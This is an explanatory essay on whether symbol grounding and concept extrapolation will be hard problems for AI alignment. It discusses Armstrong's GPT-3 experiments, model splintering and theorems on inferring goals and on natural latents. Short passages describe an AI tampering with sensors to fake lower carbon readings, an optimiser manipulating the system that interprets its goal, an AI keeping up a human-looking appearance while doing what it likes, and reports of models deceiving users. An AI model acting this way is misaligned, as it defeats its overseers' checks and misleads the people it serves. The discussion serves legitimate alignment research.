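# Will symbol grounding and concept extrapolation be easy or hard problems for AI alignment in practice?

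## What the disagreement is about

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. People usually express their intentions in words, which an AI has to connect to the right things in the world. Philosophers and computer scientists call this symbol grounding. The AI also has to extend the words' meaning to situations that nobody had in mind when choosing them, which some alignment researchers call concept extrapolation. An AI with the instruction "ensure human flourishing" fails at grounding if its internal symbol for "human" corresponds to something other than humans. It fails at extrapolation if it handles ordinary lives well but reaches a bizarre conclusion about an unusual case, such as a person with a partly artificial brain.

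Researchers disagree about how hard symbol grounding and concept extrapolation will be in practice. The solved-by-default view is that the ordinary training of capable models will solve both. The open-problem view is that models will get at least one of them wrong in ways that matter unless somebody deliberately solves it.

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, a little at a time, so that its outputs on a large set of examples score better. For a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, the score mostly measures how well the model predicts the next word of text that people wrote. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A reward is a number that a person or a program assigns to a system's behaviour, and training makes behaviour with a high reward more likely. A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike a system's training data, as a night-time street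 is for a driving system trained only on daylight scenes.

### The exchange of January 2023

In January 2023 Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher at the Oxford company Aligned AI, wrote a short online post about how GPT-3 could help teach an AI human goals. He had earlier proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal the goals of an agent that may be irrational. An observer also needs normative assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. In the post, Armstrong argued that language models can supply these assumptions, because human writing often describes people doing things for reasons, and a model that learns from this writing also learns these assumptions.

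Armstrong tried this on a few small stories, including one about a chess champion playing his young daughter. In another, the narrator grows red in the face and shouts insults at some people. Armstrong asked GPT-3 whether the narrator wanted to help them, and it answered that this did not sound likely. When he asked whether any context would change that, it answered that the people might have done something wrong and the narrator might want them to see it.

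Armstrong added two caveats, which he thought small but possibly significant. First, GPT-3 worked only on text, so it handled descriptions of behaviour and goals. An excellent textual grasp of "ensure human flourishing" is of little use if the AI's concepts of "human" and "flourishing" differ from ours. Second, nobody has a definition of either word that covers every future situation, so the AI would have to extend both much as people would and avoid dangerous edge cases.

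A commenter disputed both caveats. On grounding, the commenter argued that text reflects the world it describes. "Dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a model that learns the statistics of text also learns facts about dogs. The commenter expected grounding to be no problem for sufficiently capable models and doubted that it was much of one even for the models of the day. On extrapolation, the commenter argued that concepts should extend well to the extent that they are natural abstractions, meaning concepts that many different learners would arrive at because they summarise what matters for prediction. The commenter admitted that "these problems will be easy" is not very valuable feedback, but objected that nobody had clearly established that either problem would be a hurdle.

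The dog example is favourable because "mammal" has a fairly sharp boundary that biologists agree on. Others in the same discussion pointed out that people use "flourishing" in ways that leave a lot unspecified, and that the word means different things to different people. A model could learn everything about flourishing that can be learned from text and still not find a single answer to what it means.

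Armstrong instead argued that even if a system has a correct model of the world, goals phrased in words will put it under pressure to shift those words away from their correct meanings, because "ensure human flourishing" is much easier to achieve if the meanings can change. The commenter answered that this happens only when the optimising system also controls how the goal is interpreted. A language model that predicts text gains nothing by distorting a word's meaning, so the commenter suggested having one system pursue the goal while another interprets it. The reply was that the optimising system would then have a reason to manipulate or fool the interpreter, which is another kind of grounding failure.

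Under the commenter's condition, the worry applies to a language model working as an agent, which interprets its instructions and then acts on that interpretation over many steps, but not to a pure text predictor. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the pressure is in such an agent.

### An AI trained on videos of happy people

An example from Armstrong shows how the two problems connect. Developers train an AI on videos of happy people, hoping that it will learn to make people happy. The reward has at least two possible interpretations, more happy people or more videos of happy people, and every training example fits both equally well. Human happiness is the intended concept. The video is a proxy, a feature that matches the intended concept in training but differs from it elsewhere.

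Symbol grounding, in this case, is the question of whether the AI's internal symbol for "happy" stands for how people's lives are going or for a pattern of pixels. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) argued that this is a practical problem that algorithms have to solve at least to some extent. He imagined a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, and a short text in both Linear A and English. The encyclopaedia holds far more information than the short text but is nearly useless alone. A reader who has both can decipher the whole encyclopaedia. The analogy suggests that a small amount of the right evidence connecting symbols to what they stand for may be enough, though the AI would still need a source for that evidence.

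Model splintering is Armstrong's name for the moment when features that used to occur together stop doing so, or features that used to make sense no longer do. In the training videos, a smiling face goes with a real person, a pleasant feeling and a life in decent order. An AI with a video generator could produce the smile without a person, and one with a drug that fixes the face in a grin could produce it without the feeling. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he took his example from physics. When physicists gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, some of the older results built on it still held, and physicists had to find a new framework and extend those results into it.

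Concept extrapolation responds to splintering by extending a concept learned in familiar situations to situations where its old definition no longer determines what the concept covers. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Doctors once defined death as the stopping of the heart, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together. Medicine has since made it possible for these features to occur separately, so a police AI using the old definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. People changed the definition to one based on the brain, and a technology for repairing brains would force them to change it again. When the concept states a goal or a value, the primer calls this process value extrapolation.

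Franklin and colleagues expect splintering nearly everywhere, since in their view every human concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of correlated features. They treat it as a kind of out-of-distribution behaviour, though not all such behaviour requires a decision about the concept. A black-and-white film is out of distribution for an AI that has only seen colour, but nobody has to decide what counts as happiness to classify it, as they do with the drugged grin. An AI can also cause splintering itself. Franklin and colleagues describe an AI whose task is to lower carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors. Once it can tamper with the sensors, it can lower the reading without lowering the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, even if nothing else in the world has changed.

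Armstrong holds that solving value extrapolation would also solve symbol grounding, at least in part, and the happy-videos case is his argument for it. The AI need not guess which reading the developers meant. Suppose that it generates both as candidates and values each with diminishing returns, so that the millionth unit of anything counts for less than the first. Logarithmic returns make a convenient illustration. If the AI gives weight *w* to happy people and 1 − *w* to videos, it will choose the share *x* of its resources for happy people that maximises

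*w* log *x* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *x*),

and the maximum lies at *x* = *w*. An AI that puts nine times as much weight on videos as on people will still spend a tenth of its resources on making people happy. Without diminishing returns it would spend nothing on them. The universe may fill up with videos, as Armstrong allowed, but the people in it do well too.

One objection was that this works only in a toy world with two hypotheses. If training leaves twenty yes-or-no features of the goal open, there are 2²⁰ candidate goals, about a million, and with equal weights the correct one receives a millionth of the resources. But many of the other candidates differ from the correct one only in irrelevant features, such as whether the happy people live in blue houses or green ones. These features multiply good and bad candidates alike, so the share of good candidates doesn't change. If *k* relevant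 features all have to be right, that share falls to 1 in 2ᵏ. Extra features of either sort also spread the training data more thinly, which lets more wrong candidates fit the data. The argument therefore depends on how many relevant features the training data leave open, and nobody in the discussion offered an estimate.

Another critic said that the scheme makes grounding unnecessary rather than solving it. That seems right, since the AI never finds out which reading the developers meant. But it must still be able to form the intended concept to put it on the list.

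### Three questions that run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the following as one question:

1. Does the system represent the intended concept?
2. Does it extend that concept to new situations as people would?
3. Does the concept govern what the system does?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. The happy-videos AI might model human happiness very well because this helps it predict what people in videos will do next, yet still aim to produce videos rather than make people happy. Or it might pursue human happiness but extend the concept badly, counting a population of drugged, grinning patients as happy.

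In January 2023, the commenter mostly argued that models of human values would be rich and that natural abstractions would extend to new situations. Armstrong's reply about sliding words concerned what governs the system's behaviour. They could both be right, since the commenter was describing what models represent and Armstrong was describing how an optimiser would use those representations.

The disagreement about representation depends largely on what grounding is supposed to be for. LessWrong's *Symbol Grounding*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this debate takes place, treats grounding as a precondition of intelligent behaviour, including language processing. If that is right, a model that handles language well must have grounded its words, and the problem is solved. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, start from the fact that language models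 write meaningful-looking text on a wide range of topics after learning from text alone, with no direct contact with the world. Either text can ground words, or fluent language does not require grounding, in which case a model's capability is poor evidence that its words are grounded.

A contributor to *Has the symbol grounding problem just gone away?*, another forum discussion, thought the problem had changed form. In this view, training moves a model's category boundaries to places that happen to give some grounding, but the grounding is fragile and may drift once the training pressure stops. The problem then lies in how the model extends its concepts to new cases, so a test on familiar cases would not reveal it.

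In 2026 the AI safety researcher known as Davidad took the optimistic side in *Dialogue*, an online debate about whether there is a natural abstraction of good. He believes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 the leading models grasped what it means to be good, whereas earlier ones had only mirrored human values. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to gain strategic ability is to learn practically all human concepts and make them more coherent. But he also says that models often try to deceive their users and don't robustly act on the concept of good. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam. On the three questions, his position amounts to a yes on representation, a fairly confident yes on extension and a qualified no on conduct.

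His opponent denied the whole sequence, arguing that neither humans nor language models have discovered such a concept and that human morals fail badly outside people's regular experience. The opponent added that models give contradictory answers about what a good policy would be, and that these depend heavily on the prompt.

Davidad's evidence is hard for anyone else to check. He says that his confidence returned through talking to the models, which he grants should make some readers very suspicious, and that question-and-answer benchmarks do not capture the quality at all. When the two men debated specific cases, they also disagreed about the moral weight of abortion in the first weeks of pregnancy and about whether a fetus's viability marks a real moral boundary. If two reflective people extend a concept differently, "as people would" does not pick out one answer for a machine to match,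 and neither man's thesis removes this difficulty.

That bears on whether an AI must extrapolate human values at all. In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, Armstrong repeated his claim that a full understanding of value extrapolation is necessary for alignment and almost sufficient, because some situations are morally underdefined. He then considered an alternative from a critic, Rohin Shah, who thinks that a well-motivated AI can simply ask people what they want. It would explain the options and their consequences informatively, and if people's answers depended on the phrasing, it would ask how they wanted to be asked. This would greatly reduce the need for extrapolation, but the AI would still have to judge which consequences people would want to hear about and what counts as informing them rather than steering them. In the same post, Armstrong made a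 similar objection to relying on an AI that sticks to actions with typical consequences. He argued that at superhuman levels of ability, this rule only requires the consequences to look typical to a human observer, so the AI can do what it likes as long as it keeps up that appearance.

### What "by default" means

People who say that alignment will happen by default may have different mechanisms in mind. The strongest version is that intelligence itself leads to morality, so a mind superior to ours in every other field would be morally superior too. Davidad says he believed this from 1999 to 2012. It contradicts the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The view that grounding and extrapolation will be solved by default requires only that training on what humans have written and done gives a model human concepts, and that these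 concepts end up guiding its behavior.

Other versions of the optimistic view are about institutions. Companies want to sell products that work, so the market may keep badly misaligned systems from being released. Or the market may not be enough alone, but the usual concern of laboratory staff, existing social norms and predictable regulation may make up the difference. Someone can hold either view and still think that grounding and extrapolation are hard, provided that failures appear early enough for bad publicity, lawsuits or financial incentives to get them fixed.

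It is also unclear what "ordinary training" includes. One reader of Armstrong's 2023 post repeated his prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback gave the same sensible answers that Armstrong had reported. The original, which had only learned to predict text, gave a huge range of creative answers that were useless for the purpose. So the ability Armstrong described, or at least the reliable display of it, came after people had chosen what to reward. The reader noted that OpenAI had not revealed the details of the fine-tuning, and that other people with other specifications could have done it differently. Such fine-tuning is a normal part of making a chatbot, so it is reasonable to count it as default, but the solved-by-default view then becomes a claim about training on text and human feedback together.

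Forecasts also differ in how much alignment they have in mind. John Wentworth, who proposed an early scheme called "alignment by default", gave it roughly a one-in-ten chance at best. One critic found that too pessimistic because training might produce partial alignment, which safeguards such as limits on a system's impact could strengthen. Partial alignment is a much lower bar than values one would be content to see a superintelligence pursue without restraint. Another writer expects chatbot training to produce systems about as well disposed to humanity as people are to one another, somewhat humane but unwilling to give up meaningful resources for humanity's future. On that forecast, weak alignment may well come by default, but humanity could still permanently lose most of its say over what happens.

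## What formal results show about learning the intended concept

Two theorems bear directly on whether a learner will learn the intended concept, and they appear to disagree. The first, from 2018, implies that an observer who knows all of a person's behavior still cannot work out what the person wants. The second, from 2025, gives conditions under which two learners with very different internal models must have a concept in common. The proofs are short, but it is hard to decide whether their premises hold for real people and AI systems.

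### Behaviour does not determine a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An AI using it might watch a driver, work out what she is trying to achieve, and then drive better than she does. Most of these methods assume that people pursue their goals perfectly, apart from random mistakes in some cases. But real mistakes are more systematic. For instance, people repeatedly underestimate how long their projects will take. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked whether an observer could infer a person's goals and their irrationality at the same time.

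In their set-up, a person's policy π specifies which action the person takes in every possible state of the world. A reward function *R* gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and stands for what the person wants. A planner *p* takes a reward function and turns it into a policy, so it contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. Behaviour is the planner applied to the reward:

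*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer has to split π back into its two parts. Armstrong and Mindermann assume, in the observer's favor, that it already knows π in full, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching the person for longer would teach it nothing.

Even this rules out no reward function, because any *R* can be paired with a planner that ignores *R* and outputs π regardless, and that pair fits the behaviour perfectly. Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are harmless (adding a constant to every reward changes nothing), and others disappear once the observer has watched a perfectly rational agent in enough environments, but this one remains however many environments the observer sees. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the AI then does, there is some reward function that fits the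 behaviour and under which the AI's loss is at least half the worst loss possible.

Impossibility results of this kind are common when a learner has no preferences among hypotheses, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones. A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat that any sensible preference for simplicity would remove. The main result of the paper is that it doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing, and they construct three degenerate pairs:

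1. (*p*_π, 0). The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs π whatever the reward. The person wants nothing and acts as they do anyway.
2. (*p*_g, *R*_π). The reward *R*_π is 1 for the action the person actually takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The greedy planner *p*_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
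3. (−*p*_g, −*R*_π). The rewards now have the opposite sign, and the planner picks the action with the lowest one. The person is perfectly irrational and hates everything they do.

Suppose a man sets his alarm for six, switches it off when it rings, and sleeps until eight. Most people would say he wanted to get up and failed. All three pairs predict his behaviour without error, but they differ on what he wanted. Under the first, he didn't care either way. Under the second, he wanted to set the alarm and then sleep through the morning. Under the third, this was the worst morning he could have had.

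All three are also about as simple as an explanation of him can be. A program that outputs a planner and reward that fit him needs only one more short step, applying the planner to the reward, to output π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. A program that outputs π needs only a line or two more to build any of the degenerate pairs. *R*_π, for example, is "return 1 if this is the action π would take, otherwise 0". The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the minimum length. The size of that constant depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the correct pair was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as picking the largest of several numbers are short. Nobody has a general definition of "reasonable", but every language in ordinary use seems to qualify. They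 also sketch a proof in an appendix that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

A fourth construction starts from the correct pair, (*p*, *R*), and negates both parts. The planner −*p* responds to any reward as *p* would respond to its negative, so −*p* applied to −*R* gives *p*(*R*), which is π again. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

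The paper also conjectures that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It argues that a correct pair has to record which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of their social security numbers) changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct pair must count this effect as a bias, but not people's willingness to pay more for chocolate that tastes better. Nothing in π distinguishes the two. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, both between cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them.

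One critic objected that the same reasoning would show that simplicity is no guide to physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws, and that pair also has degenerate versions. One can start with a void and a law stating that everything then happens exactly as it did, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and let the laws do nothing. The critic added that the degenerate pairs are built out of π, so they are slightly longer than the shortest program for π. If that shortest program consists of the person's real goals and biases, a strict preference for simplicity would select them.

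Armstrong answered that two extra bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others almost as bad would take their place. Excluding those too would more or less require a programmer to write out the correct pair by hand. He also pointed to the pair with both signs reversed, which seems the stronger answer. A physicist loses nothing by choosing a doubly negated version of the laws, since it makes the same predictions, but an AI that maximises −*R* does the reverse of what the person wants. So the critic has a good case against the conjecture and a much weaker one against the result about signs.

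The critic's hope also requires that people contain something like a planner and a reward. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this premise, arguing that people have limited resources for thinking, that some of their values are incommensurable, and that they partly construct their preferences as they go. If that is right, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may have no separate goal for a learner to find. The theorem would be no less worrying, because designers would have to decide which parts of the mechanism the AI should serve and which it should correct, and they could not learn this from behaviour.

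### Kasparov, Deep Blue and a young daughter

The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. His example was a game that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The theorem does not rule out that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed, but Russell thought it ridiculous to believe so.

Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but he had sometimes tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, to give her confidence. He didn't want to make it obvious, and now and then she missed the trick he had left for her and he won. A record of that game would show what a record of Kasparov's might show, some weak moves followed by a victory. The two cases differ in context, because Kasparov was playing in public with $700,000 at stake. If he had been playing his own daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, nobody would assume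 that he was playing his strongest chess. Both currencies are coloured paper or cloth, and an observer couldn't tell from the moves which one is worth wanting.

Russell's example shows that people are good at inferring goals, which is consistent with the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not get from observation alone.

Armstrong tried both chess games on GPT-3 in January 2023 to see whether a language model could supply these assumptions. In the first prompt, Kasparov plays Deep Blue for a $700,000 prize and moves his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. Asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win, GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, and mentioned the money and prestige. In the second prompt, he makes the same weak move against his young daughter. This time GPT-3 answered that it was hard to be certain, but that he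 probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

The move is identical, so the difference in the answers must come from the context, which is what Armstrong wanted to show. But the second prompt also includes the fact that Kasparov "was trying to encourage" his daughter to play chess, which reveals most of the answer. Both prompts also describe the scene in words like "prize" and "suboptimal", so a person had already done part of the interpreting that a system starting from video of the board would have had to do itself.

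*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, against real people. It gave the model and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories that differed in such things as income, longevity and working conditions, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this by naming the majority's choice. If 70% of people prefer the first life, always choosing that life will match a random person's choice 70% of the time, while two random people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The study is good evidence that GPT-5.4 has learned what Americans typically value in a life. It doesn't test whether the model can tell a preference from a mistake, because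 the participants only stated what they preferred.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because text is behaviour too. A model could predict every sentence that people write about their wishes without treating any of it as information about what they want. Somebody has to decide that the output "yes, he wants to win" counts as a description of Kasparov's goal. This is a normative assumption, though a very modest one compared with a full theory of human bias. A participant in the 2023 discussion raised the more practical worry that sentences of the form "she did this, so her goal must be that" are rare in training text and often incomplete, because goals are harder to put into words than actions.

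### The mathematics of model splintering

An AI that overcomes these problems and has the right goal for the situations it knows can still go wrong when its model of the world changes. Armstrong's formalism for model splintering describes how this can happen. A model in this formalism has three parts: a set of features, a set of environments in which the model should hold, and a probability distribution *Q* that connects the features, so that knowing some helps predict the rest. For a simple model of a gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount. The environments are rooms at ordinary temperatures and pressures, and *Q* is the ideal gas law.

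A better model might add the size of the gas's molecules as a feature and replace the ideal gas law with a more accurate equation that varies by gas. A translation *q* maps each situation in the new model to its counterpart in the old one, in this case by dropping the molecules' size. One can then use *q* to translate the new probabilities into the old model and compare them with the old ones. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong explained that if they match exactly, the new model is a pure refinement. Usually they differ a little, which means the old model was partly wrong as well as incomplete.

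Goals need translating too. If *R* is a reward on the old features, a reward *R*\* on the new features is a candidate translation when

*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

for every new situation *e* that has a counterpart in the old model. There are usually many candidates. In Armstrong's example, a machine sorts red cubes from blue eggs and gets one point for each red object. It then learns to notice shape, texture and glow as well, and finds that the red objects are all smooth cubes that don't glow in the dark, while the blue ones are all furry eggs that do. Counting red things, counting cubes and counting smooth things now give the same score, as does any weighted average of them. Then a red, furry cube comes down the belt. It scores one point for being red and none for being smooth, so the translations disagree and the reward has splintered.

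"Count the red objects, except for that furry one" also satisfies the equation, since the furry cube has no counterpart in the old model. Someone could write a similar exception for any new object, so every reward would splinter whenever one appeared. Armstrong's solution is to allow only "natural" translations, roughly those that follow simply from the old reward, though he conceded that "simply" is a loose term here. His solution again relies on the preference for simplicity that failed to identify human goals, but the task is easier this time because it starts from a goal that someone has already supplied.

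Armstrong does draw one piece of practical advice from the formalism, which is to compare each new model directly with the original training situation and not with the model just before it. If the machine moves into a wider world while it can still see only colour, it will go on counting red objects. If it later learns about shape, its current goal will plainly be about colour. Comparing it only with the previous model would therefore hide the unresolved ambiguity in the original training, where the reward could just as well have been for cubes.

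The formalism gives no way to choose among the candidates. Armstrong said on AXRP that it was so general that toy examples of success and failure were equally easy to write, and that he wasn't sure it was useful except as a tool for thinking. In slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, a research centre for applied mathematics, he listed its faults: the features fit poorly into the category theory he had built around them, its universality is easy to obtain, and the transitions between models, which the formalism was meant to explain, are not so easy to understand.

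### Concepts that flip at an arbitrary date

Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, pursued the problem of exceptions with an example. Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new record length almost every day, so the world constantly enters a state that no training data covers. All the evidence that Filan wants a high bank balance fits equally well with his wanting a high balance until the blockchain reaches some length it has not yet reached, and a low one from then on. Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle with "grue", an invented colour that applies to things that are green before some future date and blue after it, so that every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue".

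Armstrong's method of dividing resources between happy people and videos fails here, because a bank balance can't be both high and low. Armstrong accepted that his method doesn't really work for strictly opposed values.

He first replied that a real wish to reverse course on some date would leave traces, such as remarks about cashing out, and that without them an AI should ignore the possibility, just as scientists ignore grue. He then suggested that odd extrapolations cancel out. For every candidate extrapolation in which human life suddenly stops mattering, there is another in which it suddenly matters twice as much, and the average of zero and two is one. Filan objected that if the candidates are "the same as before" and "the exact opposite", the average is zero and the AI ends up caring about nothing. Averaging works only if the candidates are spread evenly around the old value, and that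 choice of candidates needs a justification.

Armstrong compared the problem to induction in science, where a learner also needs some prior expectation about which patterns will continue. He gave two reasons to expect that values won't flip. The first, which he didn't want to rely on, is that values that flip are slightly more complex to describe. The more important reason is that none of the other things people value behave this way, and people would say, if asked, that they don't want their values to reverse when a blockchain grows. He acknowledged that, by his own theorem, inferring values from these observations requires further assumptions. A programmer could also add a rule by hand that values don't reverse for no reason.

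That seems a good enough answer to the blockchain, since everyone would endorse the rule. The problem is the phrase "for no reason". Filan's other example of a new feature was a world where somebody has turned off everyone's consciousness. Formally, this and an extra block on the chain are both changes in a feature that never varied during training. People see at once that one matters and the other doesn't, and the AI has to get that judgement from them. Its own data can help only with features that do vary, because the AI can't learn from that data what follows from a change that has never happened. Armstrong gave the example of training images that show a zero above a zero, or a one above a one. If the system also sees unlabelled images of a zero above a one, it can discover that the top and bottom digits may differ.

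### Why limited learners might share concepts

The 2018 theorem concerns a learner with unlimited computing power that chooses hypotheses only by fit and simplicity. The alignment researcher John Wentworth starts instead from the limits of real learners. In *Alignment By Default*, he imagines a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. In one sense the simulation contains all there is to know about human values, since it predicts everything those people will do. But nobody could use it to direct an AI towards human values without knowing where among the molecules the values are. Predictive power alone doesn't provide that knowledge, so Wentworth agrees with the pessimists up to this point.

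He then notes that the same holds for trees. A molecular simulation of a forest contains the trees without picking them out. Yet neural networks of many designs, trained only to predict, often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple combination of a few. Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction. Most facts about a tree, such as the positions of its molecules or the pattern of its bark, have no detectable effect on anything far away, because random disturbances in between drown them out. The concept "tree" summarises the few facts that do. The simulation doesn't need a summary because it tracks every detail at every step. A real system can't track that much detail, so the summary should be useful to it.

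Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way, and that human values are part of the information in it, much as a branching pattern is part of the information about a tree. He answered the objection that evolution assembled human values haphazardly by arguing that it assembled trees haphazardly too, and "tree" is still a good concept.

He later narrowed the claim, saying that *Alignment By Default* had communicated it poorly. He endorses the claim that the things people value, such as children, forests and friendships, are natural abstractions, and that a capable learner will have concepts of them. He leaves open whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. He thought, without much confidence, that niceness and cooperation were better candidates, and acknowledged that even these might be natural only in a world made up mainly of human minds.

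Another participant in that discussion distinguished two meanings of the broader claim. Many alien civilisations would have a concept of a sphere, because spheres are common everywhere. Hardly any would have a concept of the exact shape of a human body unless they dealt with humans, and then they would soon want a shorthand for it. Human values are probably more like the body than the sphere. An AI that develops among people will very likely learn a concept of what they value, because it needs one to predict their behaviour, whether or not it adopts those values.

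### The natural latents theorem

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns part of Wentworth's informal argument about distance and noise into a theorem. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is not observed directly but helps explain what is observed, as "infection" explains both a fever and a rash. For two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, a latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

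- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ tell a learner nothing more about each other. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough to work out Λ without the other. In symbols, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The standard example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Temperature is redundant because measuring any one region gives the temperature of the whole. It also mediates, because once the temperature is known, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one region doesn't help predict the motions in another region some distance away.

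Suppose Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same world. They divide their observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way and make the same predictions about both. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but the two latents may otherwise be completely different. The theorem is that Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. When both are natural, each determines the other, so they represent the same concept, even if they encode it differently.

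The proof starts from the fact that Bob's latent mediates, so everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common must pass through it. If Alice's latent can be read off from either part alone, it belongs to what they have in common, so Bob's latent contains it. Conversely, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since it mediates trivially. For Alice to have her guarantee, her latent must therefore be a function of *X*₁. By the same reasoning it must also be a function of *X*₂, which gives the redundancy condition.

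Real concepts satisfy the two conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors. They measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation to within ε₁ bits and Alice's satisfies redundancy to within ε₂ bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

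### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, where every bias between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely. The data are two batches of 1,000 flips, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Suppose Bob's concept is the bias itself, the long-run share of heads, and Alice's cruder concept is whether the first batch came out mostly heads or mostly tails.

Bob's concept satisfies mediation exactly. If you know the bias is 0.7, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second any better. Alice's concept is nearly redundant, because she can read it off the first batch and can usually guess it from the second. With a bias of 0.7, each batch will contain about 700 heads, give or take 15 or so, and both will look like "mostly heads". Her guess is unreliable only when the coin is nearly fair. From 1,000 flips, she can estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way, and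 the chance that the bias lies that close to one half is about 0.06. In those cases the second batch leaves close to one bit of uncertainty about the first, so the average should be around 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

With ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that knowing Bob's concept leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Calculated directly, the uncertainty is roughly 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is somewhat loose. Someone who knows the coin's bias can nearly always tell Alice whether the first batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails, even if they have never used the phrase "mostly heads".

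Alice can't do the reverse translation, because "mostly heads" doesn't tell her whether Bob's number is 0.55 or 0.95. Her concept fails mediation because knowing whether the first batch had 550 heads or 950 would still help an observer predict the second. The bias to ten decimal places mediates but fails redundancy, because 1,000 flips can't reveal it that precisely. A bias rounded to a sensible precision comes close to meeting both conditions, though finer rounding would make it less redundant and coarser rounding would make it a worse mediator.

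The example also shows how weak a condition "determines" can be. Bob's latent could have been the complete list of flips in the first batch, and it would have determined Alice's concept perfectly, just as a record of every molecule determines whether something is a tree. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it doesn't limit how complicated the translation is or give a method for finding it, so the problem Wentworth raised about the molecular simulation remains. The further conclusion that a network contains a simple representation researchers could locate depends on his informal argument that limited systems favour compact summaries. Wentworth and Lorell haven't proved this, but they say we should intuitively expect it, and they support it with evidence that different networks develop similar representations.

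Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires that *X*₁ and *X*₂ each fully determine some shared quantity and are otherwise unrelated. Many pairs of things in the world are related more loosely.

### Whether the two theorems conflict

These formal results don't guarantee that an AI will learn the intended concept. The result about reversed signs shows this most simply. Suppose a long chess tournament reveals one stable fact about each player, which an observer can recover from either half of the tournament alone, and nothing else connects the halves. The natural latents theorem then guarantees that any two learners who meet its assumptions will both have this fact in their models. But one learner may describe a certain player as aiming to win and playing well, while the other may describe him as aiming to lose and playing terribly. These descriptions are renamings of each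 other and carry the same information, so they count as the same concept under the theorem. But an AI trying to help the player would help him win if it used the first description and help him lose if it used the second.

Biases raise a similar difficulty. A taste for dark chocolate shows up in a person's purchases year after year, and so may a tendency to overpay after seeing a large number. A good predictive model will include both, but we can't tell from their being natural which is a preference and which is a mistake.

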